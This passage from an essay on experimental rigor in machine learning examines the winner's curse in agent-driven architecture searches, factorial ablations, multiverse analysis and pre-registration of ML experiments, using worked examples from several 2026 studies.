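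Keeping any change that beats the best score so far is a lenient rule. Suppose all 700 changes were useless and scores differed only by random noise. The first change would have a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. These chances add up to about six, so the agent would keep about six useless changes on average. Twenty is far more than that, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole list, but it may explain part of it. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion that simonpure posted noted that one of the kept improvements in an early chart of results was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

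Other loops use stricter rules. The agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) revises its own instructions, and the system rejects any revision that lowers scores by more than 0.03 on either the development tasks or a held-out set. A gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review. The 0.03 limit keeps out harmful changes, but useless ones can still pass.

### What the test on a larger model adds

The transfer to a larger model is the best evidence for autoresearch. The agent searched on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy tested the result on a 24-layer one, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The larger model's results were not used to choose the 20 changes, so the winner's curse should inflate the 11% gain on that model much less than it inflates the gain on the small one.

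The agent also worked on a different score, the loss on validation text. The 11% is the reduction in "time to GPT-2", from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, defines this as the time eight H100 processors need to train a model that beats the 2019 model GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. If the agent had only exploited quirks of the validation text or of the 12-layer model, the gain would probably have disappeared. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on company data, but Kahn mentions no comparable test of that result.

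The test covered all 20 changes together, so it doesn't show that each one works. Five good changes and fifteen useless ones could produce the same 11%. To find out which ones help, Karpathy would have to remove the changes one at a time and retrain the larger model each time, ideally with several seeds. The 11% also comes from a single training time before the changes and a single one after, and according to nanochat's submission rules, the combined test score can be noisy. The test can't show how many of the other 680 changes would have helped a larger model.

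It is also unclear how much the agent contributed. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for searching automatically over models and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. He added on Hacker News that an agent doesn't need sweeps, since it can narrow down to a good setting by trying values one after another. But he agreed that many of the changes only adjusted existing hyperparameters. Another commenter there had asked how a conventional tuning program would do with the same number of five-minute runs, and only such a comparison could settle the dispute. The 11% gain shows that the old settings could be improved, but another kind of search might also have found improvements.

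### The Three-Phase Transformer

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) is an unusually full account of a one-person search, with sixteen numbered experiments and many results that went against the design. The idea comes from three-phase electric power, in which three currents are a third of a cycle apart. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Abu Ayyash divided this list into three equal stripes and rotated each stripe by a different angle in every layer. The score is perplexity, another form of the loss, so lower is better.

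The search turned up a combination that a fixed plan would probably have missed. Abu Ayyash first tested the stripes as a replacement for RoPE, a standard way of telling a model where each word stands in a text. They did clearly worse, with a perplexity of 62.3 against RoPE's 53.9. Abu Ayyash then realized that the two methods act in different parts of the model and tried them together, which brought perplexity down to 46.2. A sweep designed only to test whether stripes beat RoPE would have correctly found that they don't, but it wouldn't have tested the two together.

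#### Testing components in every combination

Abu Ayyash next added six components to the design one after another. The third made the model worse, so the last three, which were added on top of it, didn't get a fair test. Abu Ayyash then ran all 64 combinations of the six, which took about three hours. Each component's effect is the average of the 32 runs with it minus the average of the 32 without it. Every run contributes to all six estimates, and each estimate has less than a fifth of the noise of a comparison between two single runs.

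| Component | Change in perplexity when added in sequence | Average change across the 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning the attention heads with the stripes | −0.09 | −0.74 |
| Normalizing each stripe separately | −0.17 | +1.91 |
| Forcing the stripes to sum to zero | +1.36 | +1.22 |
| Switching off a stripe at random during training | +5.86 | +4.12 |
| Shrinking the model | +9.77 | +9.06 |
| Letting the model learn the angles | −2.53 | −0.005 |

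The full grid was worth running because it showed that learned angles (last row) did nothing on average, even though they seemed to help a lot when Abu Ayyash added them at the end of the sequence. Either they helped only a model that the earlier components had already damaged, or the improvement was luck.

The grid also gives reason to doubt one of the paper's conclusions. Abu Ayyash gave the four best combinations ten times as much training, and the two with separate normalization did best. Since this component had raised perplexity by 1.91 on average in the short runs, Abu Ayyash concludes that short runs can give the opposite answer to long ones. That can happen, but the four combinations form two pairs that differ only in this component, and within those pairs it had raised perplexity by only 0.02 and 0.07 in the short runs. Most of the 1.91 came from combinations that never got a long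 run. The advantage after long training was only about 0.02, less than half the standard deviation of 0.046 that Abu Ayyash later measured across five seeds. The long runs therefore show that separate normalization does little harm in a good combination, but they are weak evidence that it helps.

#### Seed 42

Abu Ayyash then asked whether three was the right number of stripes. In a small model with 5.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one stripe did better than three. In a model with 123 million parameters, three stripes did better than one at all 30 checkpoints during training. This suggested that three stripes help only in larger models, but both large runs used seed 42, so Abu Ayyash repeated the comparison with two more seeds.

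| Seed | Perplexity with three stripes | Perplexity with one stripe | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (original comparison) | 16.06 | 16.17 | Three stripes |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | One stripe |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | One stripe |

The average difference is now 0.08 in favor of one stripe, with a standard error of 0.09, which is too small to tell the two designs apart. The 30 checkpoints all came from the same two runs and shared the same chance variation, so they were not 30 independent confirmations.

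Abu Ayyash calls seed 42 an outlier because it was the best of the three seeds for one design and the worst for the other. With only three seeds, any given seed has a two-in-nine chance of landing at opposite extremes, so seed 42 may not be unusual. In the small model, it was the worst of five for the three-stripe design. Using the same seed for both designs didn't cancel out the luck, although researchers sometimes hope it will.

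Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, had similar doubts about a series of changes to a language model, the best of which had improved it by only 2%. Thomas trained seven more models to measure the noise. The results varied quite a lot with the random starting weights but little with the randomness during training. For a model like this one, repeating a run from the same starting weights would therefore greatly understate the noise.

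#### Why the design beats its baseline

The paper's main result is that the three-stripe design had 7.2% lower perplexity than a RoPE-only baseline in the larger model. Abu Ayyash trained the baseline with one seed, but estimates that the gap is about nine times the noise if the baseline varies as much as the new design, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The cause of the gain is less certain. The design does just as well with a single stripe, so the division into stripes adds nothing measurable at this size, though Abu Ayyash lists it among the parts that produce the gain. The gain could still come from the rotation or from a fixed signal that the design adds to mark each word's position. It could also come from a difference in the baseline, which multiplies its word representations by a constant. Abu Ayyash had removed this step from the new design. In the small model, removing it together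 with a related set of scales had cut perplexity by 3%. The baseline never got the same change, so some of the 7.2% may come from a simplification unrelated to the use of three phases.

Readers can work this out only because Abu Ayyash published the failed variants and the later seeds, even though a paper reporting only the final design and the 7.2% figure would have looked stronger.

### What failures are worth

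A log of failures can also improve the search itself. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve the training code for three tasks. Of 1,197 trials, 45 produced improvements, 592 ran properly but didn't help, and the rest crashed, exceeded a size or time limit, or missed a required accuracy. The system recorded each trial's hypothesis, code change, score and any reason for failure, and showed the agents a selection of these records before their next proposals.

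Ning and colleagues ran a search without the shared records on one task to measure what the records contributed. In 200 trials, this search found three improvements and reduced the loss by 0.33%. With the records, 200 trials yielded 16 improvements and a 0.73% reduction. The difference is large, but each figure comes from a single search, and two searches with the same rules could also differ. Measuring a noise floor for searches would require repeating the whole search several times, which few teams have the resources to do.

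The records also helped agents combine changes that were worth little separately. In one task, agents had a fixed time to train a small language model. One agent found and replaced a slow method in the attention code. Agents later used the time saved to train on more text, which raised the test score. Researchers who judged each change only by its immediate effect on the score could have discarded the first one.

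Public competitions can preserve similar discoveries. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one of the accumulated changes, which limits each training document to its first 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Without this limit, a single long document could supply about a quarter of the data in one training step. Researchers usually find practical details like this by looking closely at a working system, and would be unlikely to list them in a plan. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports that results on one track of the competition must exceed a statistical noise floor, so nobody can win just by trying many random seeds.

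A large number of trials doesn't guarantee that a search covered much of the design space. Of the 1,197 trials by Ning and colleagues' agents, 157 counted as changes to the model's architecture, under a strict definition that misses some such changes. Ning and colleagues say the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of loops like autoresearch, found that an agent tried many kinds of change in the first 60 or so rounds, including a new optimizer setting, a different normalization layer and longer training texts. Later the variety shrank, which the researchers call "algorithmic mode collapse". If the last 500 of 700 experiments are small adjustments to the same few settings, the search provides little evidence about the rest of the design space.

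### Comparing models that other teams built

No single team can afford to train dozens of large language models just to compare design choices. But many teams have trained such models and published the details, so researchers can look for patterns across them.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers 92 openly available language models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each model, Liu and colleagues recorded features of the architecture, such as the number of layers and the type of normalization, and of the training data, such as the shares of code, books and web pages. Many developers hadn't published their data, so they also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and classified the results. Where they could check, the share of web-like text that a model wrote had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in its training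 data.

They then trained a predictor made of many decision trees to estimate a model's scores on 12 benchmarks. One version used only the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The other could also use the remaining features, and its error was 3% to 28% lower. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On MathQA, a set of math questions, it barely changed.

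These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the cross-validated error, and stopped when no feature helped. They then compared the two predictors on the same 92 models. The larger predictor was unlikely to do worse, because it contained only features that had already reduced the error on those models. The comparison used 50 seeds and produced p-values as small as 10⁻²², so the result doesn't depend on a lucky split. But changing the seed only reshuffles the same models, so the comparison can't show how well the predictor would work on new ones.

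#### The share of code

The most useful finding is that models trained on a larger share of computer code did better on programming tests, but above about 20% to 25% code they did worse on several language tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that 15% to 25% is a good compromise for models that need both skills. Most architecture choices mattered much less than data and model size, though the types of normalization and position encoding had a noticeable effect in some cases.

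Nobody assigned these choices at random, so the effect of one choice can be mixed up with the effects of others that tend to accompany it. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose older models have 5% code in their training data and score 50 on some test, while newer ones have 20% and score 60. Suppose also that the improvement comes entirely from better filtering of bad web pages. The share of code would then predict the score well, even though adding code to an older model would not raise its score.

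Researchers can correct only for confounders they have recorded, such as model size, and Liu and colleagues say that they lack many details of how developers optimized the models. Many of the 92 models also belong to families whose members share most of their design, so the sample contains far fewer than 92 independent decisions. Confounding is less of a problem for predicting a model's performance than for advising developers. Predictions can stay accurate as long as developers keep making the same choices together, but a developer who changes only the share of code in the training data needs to know the effect of that change alone.

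Another problem is that developers are less likely to release a model that turned out badly. Liu and colleagues say they can't correct for designs nobody trained or reported, but they checked whether the noisiest results were also the largest, a common sign of selective reporting. After they corrected for this, the estimated benefits of three popular architecture choices were small, at about 0.015 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

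Liu and colleagues then trained new models to test two of their findings, which is the check such a study most needs. The models had 460 million parameters each and differed only in their data mixture. The results largely agreed with the predictions, including that the best share of code is about 8% for language tests alone and 15% to 25% for a balance of language and code. The second finding was that more web text makes a model less truthful, but on one measure a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%.

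Because Liu and colleagues set the mixtures themselves, confounding by other design choices can't explain these results. But the runs were small and stopped after a tenth of their planned training, so they don't show that the same shares are best for a model a hundred times larger. The 92 existing models include some of that size, but their mixtures are confounded with other design choices. Each kind of evidence provides part of what the other lacks, which is a good reason to use finished models to choose which experiments to run.

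### Mapping the whole space

Researchers can also study how results vary across the design space instead of looking for the best design. In 2019 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook did this for image-recognition networks. Researchers had usually compared the best network from each family, which favors whichever family they had searched more thoroughly. His team instead drew many networks at random from each family, trained them all, and plotted the share that fell below each level of error. They counted a new family as an improvement if its whole curve was better.

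Such curves remove much of the advantage of a bigger search, because trying more settings raises a method's best score but not its typical one. But they show only how easy it is to find a good network in a family, so the family with the worse curve may still contain the best network.

#### Two disputes about training

A map can also show whether a published claim depends on choices the researchers happened to make. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis for this purpose. They list every reasonable way to carry out a study and check whether the conclusion holds in each. In one early case, a claim about relationship status, fertility and women's political preferences depended heavily on how the researchers defined "single".

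In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought the method to machine learning, where settings such as the learning rate can take any value in a range, so nobody can try them all. They first train models at settings spread evenly across the space. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then uses these results to predict the score at every other setting and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. They next train models at the settings that would most reduce the overall uncertainty, and repeat the process.

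Ordinary tuning chooses each new run from settings that may score well. Bell and colleagues compared it with mapping scores across the whole range of settings, using a simple cancer classifier with two settings. Each approach had 23 runs beyond a shared starting sample, and both found similar best scores. Tuning suggested a single good region, while the map showed a long plateau where many combinations worked equally well. Someone who also cared about fairness between groups of patients could then choose among those combinations.

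In their first case study, Bell and colleagues examined a dispute about two optimizers. An earlier paper had argued that SGD with momentum, a simple optimizer, usually gives better results than the popular Adam. Other researchers replied that SGD's advantage disappears if one also tunes epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with both optimizers across wide ranges of learning rate and epsilon.

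SGD was better over a broad middle range of learning rates. Adam was better at low rates and perhaps at very high ones, where the map's estimates were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between them, and epsilon for almost none. One setting of epsilon at which Adam does better is enough to refute the claim that SGD is always better, but the map shows that epsilon is a poor choice of hyperparameter to tune when tuning runs are limited.

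At every point on the map, both optimizers used the same learning rate. In practice, people tune the rate separately for each, and Adam usually needs a lower one. A large region in which SGD performs better therefore doesn't mean that SGD is better after tuning. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little if the learning rate is appropriate.

Their second case study concerned batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Several teams had reported that large batches produce models that do worse on new data. Others had found that raising the learning rate along with the batch size prevents this. Bell and colleagues varied both settings in 224 training runs, using three kinds of network and three image datasets.

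On two of the datasets, accuracy stayed high as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Neither setting had much effect by itself, so a study that varied one at a time could easily have missed the pattern. If it had kept the learning rate fixed, it could also have reported that large batches are harmful. This explains much of the earlier disagreement, since teams using different learning rates would have reached different conclusions about batch size.

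Bell and colleagues' evidence comes from only 100 of their 224 runs. They left out nine that failed and 115 that didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data. The third dataset, on which no model learned anything useful, accounts for 22 of the 100. Their formal test favored a joint effect of the two settings by less than two to one, or about three to one without the third dataset, which is weak support by usual standards. Dropping more than half the runs was reasonable because they wanted to compare fully trained models, but it was also an analysis choice whose alternatives their map didn't cover.

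The two case studies and the classifier example took 1,138 hours of processor time and cost about $775. Larger models would cost far more. Each point on these maps came from a single run. Bell and colleagues also accept that someone has to choose the boundaries of the space. They argue that a range is easier to defend than a single value, and that readers can see which choices the researchers considered and add others.

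#### One question in 2,430 versions

A map can also show that a question has no single answer. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number one has just heard. Vaccaro combined nine models, three instructions, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers. This gives 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could have defended.

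Vaccaro scored each version on an index that is zero when the number has no influence and positive when it pulls estimates toward itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to more than 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, each with a reasonable method. The researcher could even have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human pattern and presented this as a check on the result.

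The range alone exaggerates the disagreement. If all 2,430 versions had the same true effect and differed only by noise, the highest and lowest results would still be about three and a half standard deviations above and below the average. The winner's curse applies to the extremes of a map as well as to a single winner. It's more informative to see which choices change the results, for instance by averaging over everything except the model or the question, as Abu Ayyash did with the 64 combinations. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

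A careless or dishonest researcher could also choose what the search covers after seeing which choices give the preferred answer. Bell et al. and Vaccaro therefore suggest registering the whole multiverse before running it. Vaccaro adds that the plan should include a rule for combining the results, such as pooling them or reporting the worst case, because 2,430 answers without such a rule leave the researcher almost as much freedom as before.

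## Sweeps whose plan was fixed beforehand

The invented team's plan listed 40 mechanisms, three learning rates, two seeds per setting, one score and a winning margin of 0.020, but it had no rule for runs that crash. Suppose mechanism 23 makes training so unstable that half its runs fail. It can look as good as a reliable mechanism if the team replaces every failed run with one on a new seed, but it is eliminated if the team counts a failed run as a loss. Both rules are reasonable, so a team that hasn't chosen one before seeing the results can pick whichever gives the outcome it prefers.

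### What a plan has to fix

| Part of the plan | What to write down | What a team could otherwise do after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Variants and search space | Every mechanism, and the values or range of every setting | Add variants that resemble the current leader |
| Budget | Runs, training length and tuning effort for each mechanism and for the baseline | Tune the favorite harder or train it longer |
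| Seeds | How many, which ones, and any rule for adding more | Add seeds until a result crosses the line |
| Data | The training, selection and held-out sets, and who has already used them | Move to a benchmark that suits the favorite |
| Primary measure | One score, taken at a stated point in training | Report the best checkpoint or the most flattering score |
| Decision rule | The margin or test, any correction for multiple comparisons, and a conclusion for every possible outcome | Find a new meaning for an unwelcome result |
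| Exclusions and crashes | What counts as a failed run, whether to repeat it, and how to score it | Drop bad runs as faulty |

When researchers can't know the right number in advance, they can register a rule for choosing it. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, tested whether small image classifiers improve if they train on computer-generated pictures before real photographs. The plan set the training length by a formula based on when accuracy leveled off in a trial run, which gave 42 passes through the photographs. Under another rule, Yadav would use five seeds instead of three if the spread in a pilot exceeded 2 percentage points. The spread was 1.14 points, so Yadav kept three.

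The decision rule is easy to leave incomplete, because people tend to plan for the results they expect. Yadav's plan did not specify what to conclude if the generated pictures made the smallest classifier significantly worse, which is what happened. Yadav reported the result without interpreting it.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, studied activation steering, which changes a language model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Pinto reviewed the project's own registrations and found planned outcomes that none of its code could have produced. Half of one registered admission test had also never run. A team could catch most such problems before registering by running its analysis code on made-up results, with one set for each planned outcome.

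### Two forms instead of one

The two-stage protocol of Hofman and colleagues splits the registration into two forms so that researchers don't have to choose a model before training. The first form covers the problem, data, score, baselines, features and any changes to the raw data. Before completing this form, researchers may look at the range of each variable and at missing values, but not at how the features relate to the outcome.

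They complete the second form before opening the test data. It covers the chosen method, its seeds and hyperparameters, the computing budget, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes since the first form.

Neither form has a question about how many candidates the researchers tried. The invented team could complete both honestly without mentioning the other 39 mechanisms. Its final score would still be a fair estimate if the team hadn't used the test data in its search. But readers wouldn't learn how often the team's ideas fail, which they would need to know to judge its next idea.

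Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the protocol in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible predictors. They received the training data in advance with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study the survey responses without learning which predictors worked.

Several students had to be pushed to commit to one plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting a category and predicting a number, without a rule for choosing between them. Another student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept the average because of the plan.

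The interviews afterwards were less encouraging. When Hofman and colleagues asked what the students would do if the test score were disappointing, three described going back to the test data after making changes, which would turn the test set into a second selection set. Two of the three thought they should be able to keep updating the registration as they went, even though the researchers had just explained its purpose.

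All but one of the students saw some value in the protocol. The study shows that people can fill in the forms without understanding why the test data must stay closed, but with six people and no comparison group, it can't show that the protocol makes estimates more accurate. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, warns that because registration is "still an honor system," it shouldn't be treated as a stamp of good science.

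In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tried a form of pre-registration they defined as "reviewing and accepting a paper before experiments are conducted" (quoted by Hofman and colleagues). Most other fields would call this a registered report. It is harder to organize than simple registration because every proposal needs qualified reviewers. Two years after the second workshop, Hofman and colleagues still believed that declaring the main choices in advance was not common practice in predictive modeling, so the workshops don't seem to have changed the field's habits much.

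### A plan in a public registry

Papers from 2026 use "pre-registered" and similar terms for records of very different strength. Yadav's record is among the strongest. The plan was posted to the Open Science Framework on 13 August 2026, and the earliest run in the results file dates from 24 August.

Yadav tested whether rendered pictures of rooms, which are cheap to produce, help a classifier small enough for a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in household devices. An earlier study had reported an average gain of 7.15 percentage points, but much of that came from extreme model sizes at which the comparison model had barely learned anything. Yadav chose a sensible range of sizes before the first run. Within that range, the earlier study's gain was about 1.6 points, which became the figure to test against.

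Yadav trained five models of different sizes, with and without the rendered pictures, and compressed the models to the 8-bit numbers that such chips use. The plan called for 430 combinations of model, data and seed, and the results include all of them.

| Registered test | Change in accuracy from rendered pictures (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, compressed | +0.31 | −0.85 to +1.47 | No gain detected, and a gain of 1.6 ruled out |
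| Smallest model, compressed | −0.45 | −0.81 to −0.08 | Slightly worse |
| Largest model, uncompressed, with a quarter of the photographs | −1.07 | −1.95 to −0.19 | No gain even here |
| Change before compression minus change after it, main model | −0.27 | −1.55 to +1.02 | No effect of compression detected |

The first row is more useful than an ordinary null result because Yadav had specified beforehand how large a gain would matter. Without that threshold, a supporter of rendered pictures could reply that the study was too small. However, the interval ends only 0.13 points below the threshold of 1.6.

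The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. All ten of its comparisons used the same round of training on rendered pictures, so an unlucky round would have affected them all. When Yadav later repeated that training with new seeds, the upper end of the interval over four rounds was just above zero.

Yadav also lists departures from the plan. For example, Yadav had called a figure on scarce data "confirmatory" in the plan but had not registered a test for it, and so reported those results as description only. After reading the main results, Yadav filed a second registration for 710 further training runs, labeled them exploratory, and reported them next to the original figures without replacing any. Readers can therefore tell the planned results from the exploratory ones.

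### A plan pushed to a repository

Mangla (2026), in *Upgrade the Retriever First*, used a public code repository instead of a registry. The study concerns systems that answer questions by searching documents that have been cut into chunks. Some of these systems use a paid language model to write a title, summary, keywords and sample questions for each chunk. Mangla asked how much this adds to the free alternative of putting the section headings in front of each chunk.

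Mangla pushed the plan to GitHub at 13:45:16 on 6 October 2026 and started building the first search index at 13:46. A gap of less than two minutes is enough to show that the plan came first, if the order is certain. Mangla relies on GitHub's own record of when the push arrived, because a person can set the date on a commit (a saved change in a code repository).

The main test used 951 questions about research papers. With a search that combined keywords and meaning, the free version found 42.7% of the relevant evidence within a fixed amount of text, and the paid version found 48.1%. The gain, calculated from the unrounded scores, was 5.5 points, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 7.7. On 235 questions about software documentation, the gain was 2.7 points. This counted as a difference under the plan's rule, but the p-value was 0.057 after a correction for multiple tests, so Mangla doesn't treat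 it as confirmed.

The first gain is real for the search method in the plan, but that method was poor. Mangla had fixed an untuned way of combining the two rankings, and on the research papers it did worse than searching by meaning alone. With meaning-based search alone, the free version scored 47.8%, almost as high as the paid version with the combined search. With two stronger search methods, the paid version's advantage shrank to 1.5 and 0.4 points. Because the plan was fixed beforehand, readers can be sure that Mangla didn't pick a weak search method after seeing that it favored paid text. But a team that registers a weak baseline will still overestimate the gain.

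Mangla describes those two small differences as "equivalent" to zero, but the plan counted any difference within five points as equivalent on the research papers. That margin was chosen because a small pilot had suggested that the study could reliably detect differences of about that size. With the stronger methods, the intervals rule out a gain of 5.5 points but not a gain of two points.

The plan also called for repeat runs of the language model and a test with a reworded prompt, but Mangla did neither. The intervals therefore account for random variation in which questions were sampled but not in what the language model wrote.

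### Same-day commits, internal plans and unfinished projects

When records date a plan less precisely, readers have to trust the researchers more. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, studied a setting that limits an AI programmer to one excerpt from each file. Turning the setting off raised the share of software problems that one model solved from 39.2% to 46.8%. They committed the design on the same day they first saw this result. The repository alone can't show which came first, so readers have to rely on the run logs that the researchers released. They therefore call the experiment "design-committed" and use "pre-registered" only for designs they committed before any of the data existed.

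One of those was a test on a different model, whose score rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. Another covered four programming languages and gave a gain of 2.6 points with a p-value of 0.056. Adkins and Trapaidze had registered a threshold of 0.05 and report that the test doesn't support the claim. Without the plan, they could easily have described the same figures as a nearly significant confirmation.

They also list all fifteen hypotheses of their research program and mark four as supported. Four others were right or plausible but already known. An apparent gain of 18.2 points came from accidentally comparing two different models. Another gain fell from 8.7 points on 92 problems to 1.6 points on 499. Such a list helps a reader more than a time stamp on the winning hypothesis alone, because it shows roughly how many other hypotheses could have won.

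*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026), a structural engineering study, compares ways of choosing which simulations to run when estimating how likely a structure is to fail. Yeh avoids the term "pre-registration" because the plan was stored in the author's own repository, not a public registry. Yeh froze the plan 33 hours before the first main run, then made 13 dated amendments, eight before the main experiments and five after. One of the later amendments added a test problem that Yeh chose because of the earlier results.

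Yeh's plan had thirteen amendments, but they did not produce a favorable result for the method at its center, which combined two optimizers. Against rivals with the same selection criterion, that method won 6 comparisons on accuracy, tied 41 and lost 19. An amendment deserves more suspicion when the favored result depends on it, and readers can check this only if the researcher dates each change and states which results were already known.

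A time stamp also can't show what happened to a researcher's other plans. *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (Kumaresan, 2026) presents two projects on evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly alters a model and keeps the best versions. It also discloses four others that never produced a usable comparison. Readers therefore know that there were more than two projects, but not how the other four would have turned out.

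Kumaresan's registered rule also shows how a plan can be precise and still test little. Under the rule, a team should not build an evolutionary search if the best one-step method achieves at least 90% of the gain from the best low-compute method tried. In one project, this check took 50 to 70 GPU-hours and avoided a search estimated to take 400 or more. But the ratio compares low-compute methods only with each other, so it is 100% whenever the one-step method is the best of them, however well an evolutionary search might have done. Since the team then doesn't build the search, the rule's mistakes would rarely be discovered.

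### Forecasts need a tolerance

A team that registers a forecast commits to a number, which seems stricter than committing to a rule for picking winners. The Marin project's forecast for its Delphi models came within 0.2% of the final loss. The project also registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, in a training run planned to take about 10²³ arithmetic operations.

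Suppose such a run ended at a loss of 2.240 when the forecast was 2.252. The model would be better than expected, but the forecast would be off by 0.012. Judging whether that is a hit or a miss requires a tolerance, and if nobody set one in advance, almost any result near the forecast can pass as a success. Counting every loss at or below the forecast as a success would be worse, because a team could then succeed every time by forecasting a high loss.

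A useful tolerance applies both above and below the forecast. The team could base it on how far the same method had missed on earlier models, plus the noise floor. The team should also register a simple rival forecast, such as a straight line through the last few models. If both forecasts land within the tolerance, the result doesn't favor the more elaborate method. The team also has to keep the training recipe fixed after making the forecast. Otherwise, a lower loss may come from an improvement to the recipe, which wouldn't be evidence that the forecasting method works.

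### A registered winner is still a winner

A search overstates the gain of its best mechanism by an amount that depends on the number of mechanisms tested, how much their true gains vary, and the noise in the measurements. When the plan was made doesn't affect this amount, so the invented team overstates the gain of the best of its 40 registered mechanisms by as much as it would have without a plan.

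If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.008, the average of two seeds has a standard deviation of about 0.0057. If, in addition, the true gains of the forty mechanisms average zero with a standard deviation of 0.005, then about 44% of the 0.022 gain measured for mechanism 17, the winner, is real, or just under 0.010. This estimate ignores luck in the baseline and in the choice among three learning rates.

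The team's decision rule doesn't solve this problem, although it does limit false positives. If all forty mechanisms were useless and the learning rates made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of any mechanism beating the baseline by more than 0.020. But a strict margin makes the exaggeration worse for the mechanisms that pass. A mechanism with a true gain of 0.010 can pass only when luck adds more than 0.010, which makes its measured gain more than double the true one. This would happen even if the team had registered only that mechanism.

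In Mangla's pilot, the largest planned difference was a gain of 23.0 points from cutting documents at section headings instead of every 512 characters, based on 79 questions. In the main study, with 951 questions about other papers, the gain was 7.5 points, which is below the pilot's 95% interval of 12.9 to 33.5. Such intervals are meant for a comparison chosen without looking at the results, and they are too optimistic for the largest of twenty differences. Mangla had also changed the data preparation slightly, which may explain part of the drop.

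Yadav's registered sweep over two models and four amounts of real data is a milder case. In the one combination of the eight that stood out, rendered pictures raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.4 points when it had only a tenth of the photographs. With two new seeds, the gain was 2.4 points. The drop could be chance, and the effect clearly survived, since it was positive in all ten splits of the data.

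The explanation for the gain held up less well. When Yadav shuffled the labels on the rendered pictures, so that a picture of a bathroom might be labelled a staircase, the gain was still 3.1 points. The pictures' contribution therefore wasn't knowledge of what each room looks like. Repeating the experiment with new seeds could not have shown this, because it tests whether a gain is real, not why it occurs.

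Even a carefully planned sweep can produce a best result that the plan didn't specify. Mangla's best paid configuration beat its best free one by 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.6. However, Mangla picked both from a large grid after seeing the scores, and the paper states that the interval doesn't account for this.

Because the team must report all forty results under the plan, a reader can shrink the winner's estimated gain to account for its being the best of forty. It is better still if the team also registers a confirmation run, as Hu and Tang did in their study of self-improvement loops. Running ten new seeds each for the winner and the baseline would add 20 runs to the 246 in the sweep. This would give a new estimate of the gain with a standard error of about 0.0036, unaffected by the luck that made mechanism 17 the winner.

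### Runs that nobody recorded

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that the experiment hadn't already been run. A medical trial with hundreds of patients would be hard to run in secret. But a machine-learning team whose runs take five minutes can finish 576 of them on one machine over a weekend, register the best configuration as its prediction on Monday, and confirm it the same day.

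Such a team need not be dishonest. People run tests to check that their code works, and they remember the results. Mangla reports that a test of some search code printed scores for four questions, though none for the paid version, and that later runs hid all scores until every index was finished. Many teams wouldn't have noticed or recorded this. One of the students in the study by Hofman and colleagues suggested recording every step of data preparation and training automatically. That would help teams that forget what they ran, but it wouldn't stop a team from cheating by using another computer.

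A better protection is to make the registered test depend on something the team couldn't have seen. A test that reuses the seeds and test data of the secret runs will repeat their luck, and may match their results exactly. New seeds remove the luck of the training runs but not the luck of the test questions. The team could take its seeds from a public lottery drawn after registration and use test questions written after that date. Secret runs would then do little harm, because they could influence which mechanism the team registered but not that mechanism's score.

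Researchers who study finished language models can also register a test for the next model a company releases. Because nobody outside the company can have tried the model beforehand, this guards well against secret runs, but the results are easy to misread.

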